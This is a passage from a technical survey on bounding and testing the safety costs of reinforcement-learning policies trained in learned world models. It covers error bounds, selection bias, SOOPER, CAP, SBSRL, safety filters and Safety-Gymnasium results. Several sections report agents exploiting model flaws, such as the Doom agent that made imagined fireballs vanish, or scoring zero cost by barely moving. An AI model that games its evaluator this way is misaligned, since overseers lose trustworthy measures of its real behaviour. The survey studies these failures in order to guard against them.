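| 10,000 | 39% | 0 | 2,130 | 2,500 |

A tenfold increase in episode length multiplies the cost by nearly 100, because the robot has more chances to get stuck and then stays stuck for longer. This growth depends on lasting consequences. If the robot instead bumped the shelf with the same probability, paid a cost of 1 and drove on, the event missing from the model would add only 0.05 to the cost of a 1,000-step episode. A bound based only on the size of the transition error has to cover the case where the robot stays stuck. To get a smaller margin, engineers have to show that the environment has some additional property, such as that the robot recovers from any disturbance within a few steps.

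### Why logged data do not supply the transition error

Shmueli and Shperberg tried to estimate both errors from their training logs. The cost predictor was easy to check because the logs record the actual cost of each step. Its average bias on simulated robots with a speed limit was at most about 0.004 per step, which adds 0.05 to the 14-step margin.

The transition error was much harder to bound. Their logs record the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, between the model's prediction of its next internal state and the internal state it forms after receiving the next observation. Pinsker's inequality converts this divergence into a bound on the transition error, √(D/2). The logged divergences were between 3.2 and 6.5 per agent, which gives bounds between about 1.3 and 1.8. These bounds are useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Showing that the error is below 0.16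 would require a divergence of about 0.05.

Better training might lower the divergence, but it would not bring it down to zero, because even a perfect model has to revise its internal state when it receives new information. Suppose a door is open half the time, at random, and the model predicts exactly that. When the robot sees the door, its internal state changes from "50% open" to either "open" or "closed". The difference between the two is 0.5, although the transition error is zero. Shmueli and Shperberg also estimated this difference directly by sampling, and got values between 0.45 and 0.77. These are upper estimates that include the effect of new information, so the true error could be far lower. The logs just don't show how much lower. (The gap itself is easier to measure than to bound, by running the policy in both environments, and was about a third of the real cost in their main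 runs.)

Engineers could estimate transition probabilities by counting outcomes, as Kearns and Singh do. But a log normally contains only one outcome for each situation, so counting requires a rule for grouping different situations into one state. A rule that groups a dry floor with a slightly damp one will average their outcomes and hide the difference in risk.

Rare hazards are the hardest case. A model that omits the shelf trap predicts 99.995% of steps correctly, so adding the trap would hardly improve its average accuracy. Ten logged episodes of 1,000 steps each have a 61% chance of containing no robot that got stuck. If the cost predictor is also wrong about a hazard that never occurs in the logs, its measured bias will still be close to zero. The theorem still holds because it uses the true errors, which include the missing hazard, but errors estimated from those logs leave it out.

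Collecting more data helps, but it removes much of the reason for using a model. Showing with 95% confidence that the trap's probability is below 0.00005 per step takes about 60,000 real steps without an incident, or 60 full episodes. Running the finished policy for 60 real episodes would also reveal the trap with 95% probability, without any world model. Older data from other policies can reduce the amount of new data needed only if those policies passed the shelf in much the same way.

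A theoretical result suggests that this difficulty is not specific to neural networks. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (2020) considers a simulator that is wrong about one action in one state, when nobody knows which. In the worst case the simulator is useless, and the number of real trials the agent needs still grows with the total number of states. The paper also identifies natural conditions that rule out such cases, but an engineer would have to show that those conditions hold.

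### Selection bias

Everything so far concerns the gap for one given policy. In practice, engineers compare policies from many training runs, settings and checkpoints, and keep the one that looks best. This selection introduces another error, even if the world model is right on average.

Suppose 100 policies all have a real cost of 30, above the limit of 25. The world model estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. The average imagined cost is then 30, but the lowest of the 100 estimates is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, or about 22.5. The policy with that estimate appears to be well within the limit, although all 100 policies exceed it.

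| Policies compared | Average of the lowest imagined cost | Chance that at least one passes a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 5% |
| 3 | 27.5 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.4 | 39% |
| 100 | 22.5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 20.3 | almost 100% |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in business decisions, where the project with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than estimated. The underestimation by cost critics described earlier is the same effect, but it comes from choosing among actions instead of whole policies.

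The bias is smaller when the errors are more correlated. Similar policies tend to share the model's errors, and an error that is the same for all of them cannot make one look better than another. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the lowest imagined cost would average 24.7, which still just passes. With a correlation of 0.75, it would average 26.2.

Running more rollouts in the same model exposes the lucky policy only if the errors come from averaging too few rollouts. If the errors come from the model's dynamics, the policy will score 22.5 again.

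Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate toward the value expected before seeing it. Suppose engineers know from experience that the real costs of such policies average 30 with a standard deviation of 4, and that the estimation error has a standard deviation of 3. The correction keeps 16/25 of the estimate's distance from 30, so an estimate of 22.5 becomes 25.2, and the policy fails. The correction requires knowing the typical size of the model error, which engineers could not get from the logs.

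A bound that holds for every policy at once avoids selection bias because it also covers whichever policy the engineers choose. The simulation lemma gives such a bound if the one-step errors are small for every state and action. Lobel and Parr note that the policy with the highest reward in the model then falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the bound. An average error measured on logged data does not give such a bound, since it may be small only in the states that earlier policies visited.

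### Model exploitation

Training is a much more thorough search than comparing 100 finished policies, because each update moves the policy toward whatever scores well in the model. The result is model exploitation, in which the policy finds transitions that the model gets wrong and uses them to get high scores that do not carry over to the real environment. *RENEW* (2026) describes this as the central vulnerability of learning in a world model.

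In the classic example, *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room in the video game *Doom*. Their world model learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. The agent trained entirely inside this model, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

The agent found a way to move that kept the model's monsters from shooting. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move in a way that made it disappear. At the model's least random setting, the trained agent survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent acting at random. A safety test in that model would have rated the trained agent nearly perfect. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, says that in a world model "the agent optimizes against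 the quirks of a neural network."

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to raise a parameter called the temperature, which made the model's predictions more random, so tricks that relied on one precise prediction stopped working reliably. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that agents that did well at higher temperatures generally did better in the normal game. Extra randomness made this exploit harder, but it does not add hazards that the model never learned. Only scores from the real game show which temperature was high enough.

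*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a better model could rule out exploitation entirely. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to their true ranking. For costs, this would mean that policy A looks safer than policy B in the model but is really more dangerous. The paper proves, by a geometric argument, that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. A large enough set will contain two policies that differ by a small change, where the change improves the score in the model but worsens it in reality.

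This result is about rankings, so it doesn't show that any policy will exceed its limit. The two policies might have real costs of 3.0 and 3.1, and then the wrong order would hardly matter. A model that halves every cost ranks all policies correctly, but it predicts a cost of 20 for a policy whose real cost is 40, so that policy would pass under a limit of 25. For verification, the size of the error matters more than the order. The same paper defines a weaker form of exploitation and uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a rollout length within which a model can avoid it.

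Exploitation is also not always severe in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared a planner's predicted and actual rewards on a simulated two-link pendulum swing-up task and found only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short prediction horizon helped, as did replanning at every step, which lets real observations correct the model's errors. However, this was a single task with no cost limit, and agreement on average reward over 30 episodes is weak evidence about accidents that happen once in 1,000 episodes.

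### What an independent test model would fix

One precaution is to train a second world model and use it only to test the finished policy. This removes selection bias if the second model's errors are unrelated to those of the training model. In the example with 100 policies, the winner scored 22.5 because the training model's error happened to be in its favor. Under a test model with independent errors of the same size, it would score 30 on average and pass only 5% of the time. An agent that had learned to extinguish imaginary fireballs would probably fail this test too, because the trick depended on the details of one network.

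The benefit disappears if engineers test policy after policy on the same test model, because the test model then becomes part of the selection process. If they train a new policy after each failure and every candidate has a true cost of 30, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the first 20 will pass.

Errors that the two models share also remain, and models trained on the same recordings tend to share errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the policy that scored 22.5 in the training model will average about 26.3 in the test model and pass about three times in ten. Wang and colleagues warn that sharing data or internal representations between a policy and its evaluator can cause them to fail together. For example, a test model that reuses the training model's image encoder cannot detect an obstacle that the encoder removes.

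Disagreement between models does give some warning that an imagined rollout is unreliable. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues trained a group of small predictors alongside a world model and discarded imagined rollouts in which the predictors disagreed unusually often. In a driving simulator, their agent drove 28% farther than DreamerV3, but the severity of its crashes rose by 25%, so it was hardly any safer per meter. This may be because the agent had no cost limit, but the result shows that more reliable rollouts don't make a policy safer by themselves.

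Separate data help more than a separate network. If the test model learns from ten new episodes, there is a 39% chance that at least one contains the shelf trap, whereas a network trained on the old recordings can't learn about the trap if they don't contain it. Data collected by the finished policy are better still, because the decomposition averages errors over the states that this policy visits. Even then, the network has to learn a hazard from one or two examples among 10,000 steps, and the test model's own transition error is as hard to bound as the first model's. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends an independent evaluation on the physical system, along with shorter rollouts, fresh real data and caution where predictions are uncertain.

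## Guarantees that assume a known bound on model error

Engineers can rarely tell from logged data how wrong a world model can be about rare hazards. Many safety theorems therefore guarantee that the policy will meet its cost limit if the model's error stays within an assumed bound. Such a guarantee is useful only if engineers can justify the bound more easily than they could test the policy.

### Pessimism over a set of plausible models

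Pessimistic methods replace the single world model with a set F of models that are all consistent with the data, and require the limit to hold in every one of them:

max over f in F of C(π, f) ≤ d

Here C(π, f) is the expected cost of policy π under model f. If F contains the true dynamics, the real expected cost is one of the values under the maximum, so it cannot exceed d. LAMBDA's sampled models are a rough version of such a set. A larger set is more likely to contain the true dynamics, but it leaves fewer acceptable policies, because even standing still is dangerous under some conceivable models.

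Most methods build F from a model that gives both a prediction μ(s, a) of the next state and a standard deviation σ(s, a) for its epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of data. F then contains every function f for which

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a) for all states s and actions a

The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true dynamics for all states and actions simultaneously, including those that never occur in the data.

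Theorists often use a Gaussian process for this purpose. It predicts a function's value at a new point from data at similar points, and its error bars widen away from the data. A formula called the kernel defines which points count as similar. Vignola and colleagues use a known result for the factor β:

β = B + √(2(Γ + 1 + ln(d_x/δ)))

Γ measures how much could be learned about the dynamics from the data, and d_x is the number of state variables. B is an upper bound on the difference between the true dynamics and an initial model, accounting for both how large the difference is and how rapidly it changes. With B = 1, Γ = 10, seven state variables and δ = 0.05, β is about 6.6, so the error bars extend 6.6 standard deviations each way instead of the usual two. Data alone cannot confirm B, because the dynamics could change sharply between two recorded points, so engineers have to supply it in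 advance.

### SOOPER: a fallback policy and a running count of cost

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, apply pessimism to agents that keep learning on a real machine. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious fallback policy that is already known to be safe and tries to improve on it. Each episode involves four steps:

1. SOOPER fits a calibrated model to all the data so far.
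2. It trains a cost critic, Q, to estimate the cost of taking an action now and following the fallback policy from then on. The critic charges c(s, a) + λ‖σ(s, a)‖ for each step, so uncertain predictions raise the estimate. If λ is large enough, Q is at least as high as the cost under the worst model in F, and SOOPER never has to search for that model.
3. During the real episode, it adds up the discounted cost so far.
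4. Before each action, it adds γᵗQ(sₜ, aₜ) to that total. If the sum is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

For example, suppose the cost limit is 10, there is no discount and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. The critic predicts a cost of 2.5 for the next action and adds a penalty of 1 for uncertainty. The sum is 9.5, so the agent takes the action, which incurs a cost of 1 and brings the total so far to 7. For the following action, the predicted cost is 2.2 and the penalty is 1.1. This brings the sum to 10.3, so the fallback takes over.

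By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is at most d in every episode. The idea is that the agent takes an action only if it could switch to the fallback immediately afterward and still expect to meet the limit.

This reasoning works when outcomes are nearly deterministic, but it seems to have a gap when they are random. Suppose the model is perfect and the limit is 10. After the first action, the fallback's cost will be either 4 or 15, with equal probability. The average is 9.5, so the action is allowed. If the outcome is bad, the fallback takes over and the total is 15. If it is good, the agent has 6 to spare and can take another action that raises its expected total to 9.9. The overall average is then 12.45, above the limit. The published proof averages the fallback's cost over both outcomes, although the agent switches to the fallback only after the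 bad one.

One repair would be to sum the expected cost that each action adds to the fallback's, without subtracting anything when an outcome is better than expected. If following the fallback from the start would have incurred no cost, the first action adds 9.5 and the second adds 5.9, for a total of 15.4, so the agent would refuse the second.

The new policy trains in the world model. An imagined rollout ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the fallback's reward. This encourages the policy to avoid a handover when it can safely do better. A bonus for uncertain actions encourages the agent to collect data that shrink the error bars, so it can do more before the fallback takes over.

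### Checking the theorem's assumptions

The theorem has four main assumptions. The first is that the next state equals a fixed function of the current state and action plus independent Gaussian noise of constant variance. Engineers can check whether the model's prediction errors are Gaussian and whether successive errors are correlated, but rare events would hardly affect either check. A trap that catches a robot at random with a probability of 0.00005 per step isn't Gaussian noise, so the assumption excludes it.

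Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with a different kind of noise. They added uniform random disturbances between −0.25 and 0.25 in simulated tasks where actions range from −1 to 1. The average cost stayed within the limit on every task. This is good evidence about frequent, moderate disturbances but not about rare, severe ones.

The noise also determines how large the penalty weight must be. Noise blurs the next state, so two models with slightly different predictions give overlapping distributions, and less noise means less overlap. The theorem requires

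λ = C̄ × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √d_x) × β/σ_w

where σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise and C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, seven state variables, β = 6.6 and σ_w = 0.1, λ is about 24,000. A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted total of about 2.5. To keep the penalties alone below 2.5, the model's uncertainty would have to be about one hundred-thousandth of the noise. Averaging repeated measurements of a single situation would take billions of them to reach that precision. In practice, the weight is an adjustable setting. When Wendl and colleagues varied it on a task with a pole on a cart, higher values kept the cost within the limit consistently, with little loss of reward.

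The second assumption is that the dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, at no more than known rates, and that the bound B is known. Data can't confirm a claimed rate, though two recorded points with a steeper change between them would refute it. Collisions are especially hard to fit to this assumption because they change a robot's velocity almost instantly. The cost in SOOPER's race-car task also jumps, from zero just outside an obstacle's edge to the car's kinetic energy just inside it. No finite rate bounds that jump, so the theorem does not strictly cover the task.

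The third assumption is that the error bars are calibrated. Engineers can test this by setting aside some transitions and counting how many fall outside the bars. If about 3,000 independent transitions all fall inside, the rate of exceptions is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only for transitions like those in the sample. The theorem allows no exceptions anywhere, and even rare ones matter because training could steer the policy toward them if the model underestimates cost there. Methods that recalibrate the error bars after training leave the same problem because they usually correct only average coverage over the available data.

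Finally, the fallback policy must meet the limit under every model in the initial set. The theorem also assumes that, from every state, the fallback's cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the limit. The fallback may be as simple as braking. Engineers can test it on the real machine and, because it never changes, pool the results of all its trials. But trials from ordinary starting states show little about how the fallback performs when a newer policy has just handed over a car that is fast and badly placed.

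In most of Wendl and colleagues' experiments, the fallback was itself a policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data, so its safety also depended on a claim about model error. SOOPER makes the verification problem smaller when a simple, well-tested fallback exists, but engineers have to verify the fallback first if it is another learned policy.

### SOOPER's results in simulation and on a race car

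Wendl and colleagues ran SOOPER on five simulated tasks. They trained the fallback under physics that differed from the test physics, for example in pole length or motor strength. They did five training runs per task and averaged each cost estimate over 128 trajectories. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. Its rewards matched or exceeded those of every other algorithm that met the limit.

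The next experiment used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires, with 60 control decisions per second. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. Over five training runs, SOOPER earned roughly twice as much reward as its fallback, which came from a physics simulator, and its average cost stayed within the limit. SOOPER also stayed within the limit with a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded transitions from the real car, about ten minutes of driving.

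These results are stronger evidence for the design than for the theorem. The practical version uses an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data, and takes the spread of their predictions as σ. No theorem shows that this spread is calibrated. The theorem also bounds the discounted cost, while the experiments report undiscounted totals.

### Penalties from visit counts

A guarantee that needs no smoothness constant is possible when the number of states is finite. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes such an algorithm, CAP, which also adds an uncertainty penalty to predicted costs. In the theorem, the penalty depends on how often the agent has tried each action in each state:

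u(s, a) = √( (|S|/8n) × ln(4|S||A|/δ) )

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of visits. Engineers can compute all of this from a log, which makes the assumption on model error far easier to justify than a bound on smoothness.

The drawback is the amount of data required. In a grid of 64 squares with four actions and δ = 0.05, reducing u to 0.1 takes about 7,900 visits to every combination of square and action, or about two million in total. CAP's experiment on a grid of this size collected 15,000 samples. According to the paper, the theoretical penalty can also be so large that no policy meets the limit. CAP therefore uses κ/√n, where κ controls how heavily uncertainty is penalized, and adjusts κ after each episode with the same rule that updates a Lagrange multiplier. Because κ rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit, the adjustment can't prevent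 the first violation.

In 100 simulated grids, CAP had no violations during training. The paper presents this as support for its theorem, although the experiment used the adjustable penalty. With neural networks, CAP had some violations. A simulated running robot exceeded its speed limit in an average of 1.7 out of 100 training episodes. In a racing game with camera images, where any skid counted as a violation, an average of 93.3 out of about 200 episodes had violations. This was still a clear improvement over a standard algorithm without a world model, which had 172 violations in the same number of steps.

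### Testing a policy on sampled models

Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL, draws M random models from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is at most d − Δ in each of them. This avoids the gap in SOOPER's handover rule, because SBSRL evaluates the whole policy under each model. Its guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The margin Δ covers the remaining difference:

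Δ = ζ √d_x T² C_max/σ_w

As in the simulation lemma, the margin grows with the square of the episode length T. For 1,000 steps, seven state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1, keeping the margin to 5 requires a ζ of about 0.0000002 or less.

The number of samples must satisfy

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d_x(B²/2 + φ)))

where exp(−φ) is the probability that one state variable of a random model stays within ζ of its average everywhere. The table uses φ = 1, which makes this probability 37%. That is very generous for such a small ζ.

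| State variables | B | Models needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 59 |
| 7 | 1 | about 109,000 |
| 7 | 2 | about 4 billion |

Vignola and colleagues used 30 sampled models in their experiments with Gaussian processes and used five neural networks in the version for larger problems. They observe that far fewer samples than the formula requires were enough in practice, and state that the theorem does not apply to the neural version. The theory also does not cover the faster sampling method they used in their main Gaussian-process experiments.

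In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL met the limit in every episode over five training runs. A version that enforced the limit only in the average model violated it on both tasks. On a real race car, Vignola and colleagues first trained the networks on 25,000 transitions from a safe driver policy, then let the agent learn for 75 episodes in each of three runs. SBSRL stayed within its limit of 15, while the version that used the average estimate incurred higher costs. Because the policy kept changing as the agent learned, the 225 episodes cannot be counted as repeated trials of the final policy.

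### Looking a few steps ahead

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, aim for the stronger guarantee that the agent never enters an unsafe state. They assume deterministic dynamics and a known number of steps, H, within which any unavoidable accident must happen. For example, a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop will hit them within its braking time, so the model only has to predict that far ahead.

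Their algorithm treats a violation as the end of useful activity. From then on, the agent receives −C at every step, where

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the penalty C only has to exceed about 0.11, because a violation also forfeits all future reward. If H were 100, C would have to exceed 1.7, because the agent could collect more reward before the violation.

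To allow for model error, Thomas and colleagues use a model that predicts a set of possible next states and evaluates each action by the worst of them. If the set always contains the true next state, the agent chooses a safe action whenever some action has a high enough worst-case value. Far from the data, the set may have to be so large that no action qualifies, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

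The practical algorithm averages over the models, because using the worst case made the agent too cautious and hindered exploration. On four simulated walking and running robots, with five training runs each, it had far fewer violations than algorithms without a world model and earned similar or higher rewards. It still had some violations, which could not have happened if the theorem's conditions had held.

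### Filters that check actions at run time

A safety filter, or shield, checks each action while the agent runs and replaces those that appear unsafe. It can protect a policy trained without any safety constraint. SOOPER's handover rule is one such filter.

In approximate model-based shielding, the agent simulates many short rollouts in its world model before each action. If too many contain a safety violation, a backup policy acts instead. About 740 rollouts are enough to estimate the probability of a violation to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. This margin accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in the world model, which all the rollouts share.

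A shield based on a Gaussian process can also allow for model error. Suppose it predicts that a robot will stop 0.40 meters from a wall, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the minimum safe distance is 0.20. With error bars of two standard deviations, the worst case is 0.30 meters, so the shield accepts the action. With error bars of β = 6.6 standard deviations, the worst case is 0.07 meters, so a recovery policy takes over. The wider bars support a guarantee, but they also block many actions that would have been safe. Vignola and colleagues also note that the computation grows with the cube of the number of data points. Ten times as much data takes about 1,000 times as much computation.

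Robots with cameras need safety filters that work on images. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduces latent safety filters, which operate on a world model's internal (latent) state. In one example, a robot must handle an open bag without spilling its contents. A spill is hard to describe with equations, but engineers can label images that show one. A classifier learns from these labels to recognize failure in the latent state.

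The filter also has to recognize when failure has become unavoidable. It does this with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that works backward from failures to find all the states that lead to them whatever the robot does. In its simplest form, the calculation is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

Here z is the latent state, f is the world model, and ℓ(z) is negative if the classifier detects a failure. Suppose the bag is still upright, with ℓ = 0.8, but every available action leads to a state with V = −0.5. Then the current V is already −0.5, although nothing has spilled. If one action led to a state with V = 0.3, the current V would be 0.3 and the robot could still avoid a spill by taking that action. The filter lets the task policy act while V is high enough and otherwise switches to a second policy trained to keep V high.

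Reachability analysis gives a safety guarantee when the dynamics are known and the calculation is exact. Latent filters replace the dynamics, the definition of failure and the calculation with learned approximations, so the guarantee no longer holds. A latent filter also can't respond to information that its encoder has discarded.

*AnySafe* (2025) lets an operator define failure by supplying an image of what the robot should avoid, and the filter adapts without retraining. The constraint images used in training come from the world model's dataset, so an operator can choose hazards that resemble those data. The model may not represent an image of an unfamiliar object usefully.

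Unfamiliar situations can also make a filter too optimistic. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model predicts the outcome of actions that take a robot into a failure region. Once the imagined scene differs enough from the training data, the model predicts that the robot jumps out of the region to a safe state. A filter that relies on this prediction classifies the failure as escapable, so it can miss even a kind of failure that appeared in training.

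The proposed remedy is for the filter to count states where the model is highly uncertain as failures. The filter then no longer treats the imagined jump as an escape, because the robot must pass through such states to reach safety. It steers away from unfamiliar situations early, including some that are harmless. This works if the model's uncertainty is high when it predicts the jump.

### Is uncertainty high where the model is wrong?

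The experiments with SBSRL give some reason to think so. The agent had fewer violations when it had to meet its limit in every sampled model than when it used the average, both with Gaussian processes in simulation and with neural networks on the race car. Wendl and colleagues also found that the spread of an ensemble's predictions gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. All the agents in these experiments started with a safe policy or data about the task, except SBSRL on the simulated pendulum. Vignola and colleagues warn that a neural network trained from scratch is typically poorly calibrated at first, which is why they begin with recorded data.

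These experiments mainly measure reward and cost. A low cost may mean that the uncertainty estimates were accurate, but it may also mean that the fallback was cautious or that the robot met nothing unfamiliar. To test the estimates, engineers would have to compare them with the model's actual errors in situations missing from the training data.

Hidden conditions are the clearest case where the error estimates can fail. Suppose five networks learn how a delivery robot brakes, using data from trips with light parcels. The robot then carries a heavy load in a closed box, which none of its sensors can detect. The networks predict stopping distances of 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 meters, but the robot takes 1.20 meters to stop. The mean prediction is off by 0.40 meters, about 28 times the predictions' standard deviation of 0.014 meters. Adding networks wouldn't help, because the inputs all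 resemble the training data. A Gaussian process with the same inputs would have the same problem. Its guarantee assumes that the measured state and action determine the next state apart from noise, but here the next state also depends on the unmeasured load.

Disagreement between networks is more likely to reveal a new object if the camera can see it, because networks trained from different random starting points may respond differently to unfamiliar pixels. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that they will disagree, and if they share an encoder, it may discard information about the object before any of them receives it.

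Optimization makes these failures more likely to matter, because a policy trained on predicted cost plus an uncertainty penalty tends to move toward regions where both are low. Some of those regions are safe and well explored, but in others the networks happen to agree on a wrong prediction. Raising the penalty weight κ does little to correct these errors, because the penalty stays small when the estimated uncertainty is near zero. In CAP's experiments, fixing κ at too high a value also kept the agent from learning the task.

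A direct test would withhold whole categories of hazard, such as heavy loads, glass doors or worn tires, from training and count how often the model makes a dangerous error while its uncertainty is low. Conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds from held-out examples, can turn such counts into a statistical guarantee for similar cases. If the filter raised an alarm in all of 299 independent cases, its miss rate for cases like these would be below 1% with 95% confidence. The result would not extend to unforeseen categories of hazard.

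## Benchmark experiments on cost violations

Researchers measure the cost that the theorems try to bound by training agents on shared simulated tasks and running the finished policies there. For an agent with a world model, the benchmark's simulator serves as the real environment. Researchers can therefore measure both a policy's imagined cost and its real cost, but most papers report only the real cost.

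### Safety-Gymnasium

Many of these experiments use Safety-Gymnasium. Its robots include a simple vehicle called Point, a wheeled robot called Car, and the four-legged Doggo and Ant. In the navigation tasks, the robot moves to a goal, pushes a box to a goal, presses buttons among moving obstacles, or circles a point without crossing a boundary. In the velocity tasks, it runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. A name such as PointGoal1 gives the robot, the task and the difficulty.

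*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) describes the Goal task. The Point robot has two controls, forward force and turning. It receives 12 readings about its own motion and three sets of distance readings, which show how close the goal, the hazards and the vases are in each of 16 directions. At every step, the reward is how much closer the robot has moved to the goal, plus a bonus of 1 when it arrives. The goal then moves somewhere else, and the task continues in this way for 1,000 steps in total. PointGoal1 has eight hazards, which are areas the robot should keep out of, and one vase that it can touch at no cost. PointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and touching a vase also incurs a cost.

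A robot can drive through a hazard without ending the episode. The cost is usually 1 for each unsafe step, so the total depends more on how long the robot spends in hazards than on how often it enters them. A slow robot that takes 30 steps to cross one hazard exceeds the usual limit of 25, while a fast one could cross five hazards in four steps each and stay within the limit.

The limit of 25 is a convention. Shmueli and Shperberg use it because it is the default in SafePO, a library of standard algorithms for the benchmark. Other papers use stricter limits, such as SafeDreamer's limit of 2 for camera tasks. Younger ends each episode at the first violation, which amounts to a limit of zero. A policy that is safe under one paper's limit may therefore be unsafe under another's.

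### SafeDreamer's near-zero costs

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images as input. The version that trains a policy in the background earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and similar world-model agents, and its cost was 94.3% lower. They trained each agent in five runs of two million steps each, then turned learning off and averaged the cost over ten episodes of 1,000 steps.

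On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer also matched the reward of DreamerV3, which ignores cost. SafeDreamer's low cost on those tasks therefore can't be the result of standing still.

The 94.3% figure is relative to the other agents, so it doesn't show whether SafeDreamer met its limit. Under a limit of 2, a 94.3% reduction from a cost of 35 would just meet the limit, at 2.0, but the same reduction from 100 would exceed it, at 5.7. Huang and colleagues also normalized the costs and combined the five tasks into one score, which can hide a bad result on one task.

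The five training runs test whether the training method reliably produces a safe policy, while the ten episodes test a single finished policy. If all five runs met the limit, the calculation for trials with no failures would rule out only failure rates above 45% at 95% confidence, so nearly half of attempts to train such a policy could still fail. With three runs, which is also common, the bound is 63%.

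### Zero cost from a robot that barely moves

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, retested SafeDreamer on seven tasks, using sensor readings instead of camera images. They compared it with their own agent, SPOWL, and with TD-MPC2, which SPOWL extends. All three use world models, but TD-MPC2 ignores cost. The table gives average reward and cost per episode after five million training steps.

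| Task | TD-MPC2 reward / cost | SafeDreamer reward / cost | SPOWL reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 18.7 / 1.8 |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 |
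| AntGoal1 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 |

SafeDreamer's cost on PointGoal1 varied widely, at 10.3 ± 9.5. Its cost was zero on four other tasks. On two of these, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1, it earned about a fifth of TD-MPC2's reward, so it was doing some of the task. On the other two, DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, it earned 4% or less. Its cost on AntGoal1 was zero because it could not start collecting data there. SafeDreamer needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and the Ant's episodes can end sooner.

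Zero cost is easy to achieve in these tasks because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the robot always starts in a safe place and can stay there. On DoggoGoal1, several standard algorithms without a world model had zero reward and zero cost because their robots had not learned to walk and so stayed out of the hazards.

The cost can rise sharply once such a robot learns to move. Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams of agents that each control some of a robot's joints, with a speed limit and a cost limit of 25. On one Ant task, the constrained algorithm MACPO had a reward of 374 and a cost of 0.3 after one million steps, and a reward of 1,287 and a cost of 23.6 after ten million. On another Ant task, their own agent, CA-MAMBA, had zero cost after 100,000 steps. After 800,000 steps, its reward had doubled and its cost was 83. Its cost had fallen to 17 after one million steps, so whether it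 met the limit depended on when they stopped training.

An inactive robot also provides little evidence about the accuracy of its world model. If the model predicts no cost and the robot incurs none, this confirms the model only in the robot's starting area. The errors that matter for verification occur near hazards, where the robot never goes. A benchmark result therefore needs a reward high enough to show that the robot did its task. SPOWL's cost of 1.0 on CarGoal1 is more convincing than SafeDreamer's zero because SPOWL earned 90% of an unconstrained agent's reward.

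This comparison calls for some caution. Huang and colleagues also tested SafeDreamer on PointGoal1 with sensor readings and found almost no cost, whereas Latyshev and colleagues found a cost of 10.3. Different settings or training lengths may explain the gap. In both papers, the authors' own method performed best, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its competitors.

### How to combine several cost critics

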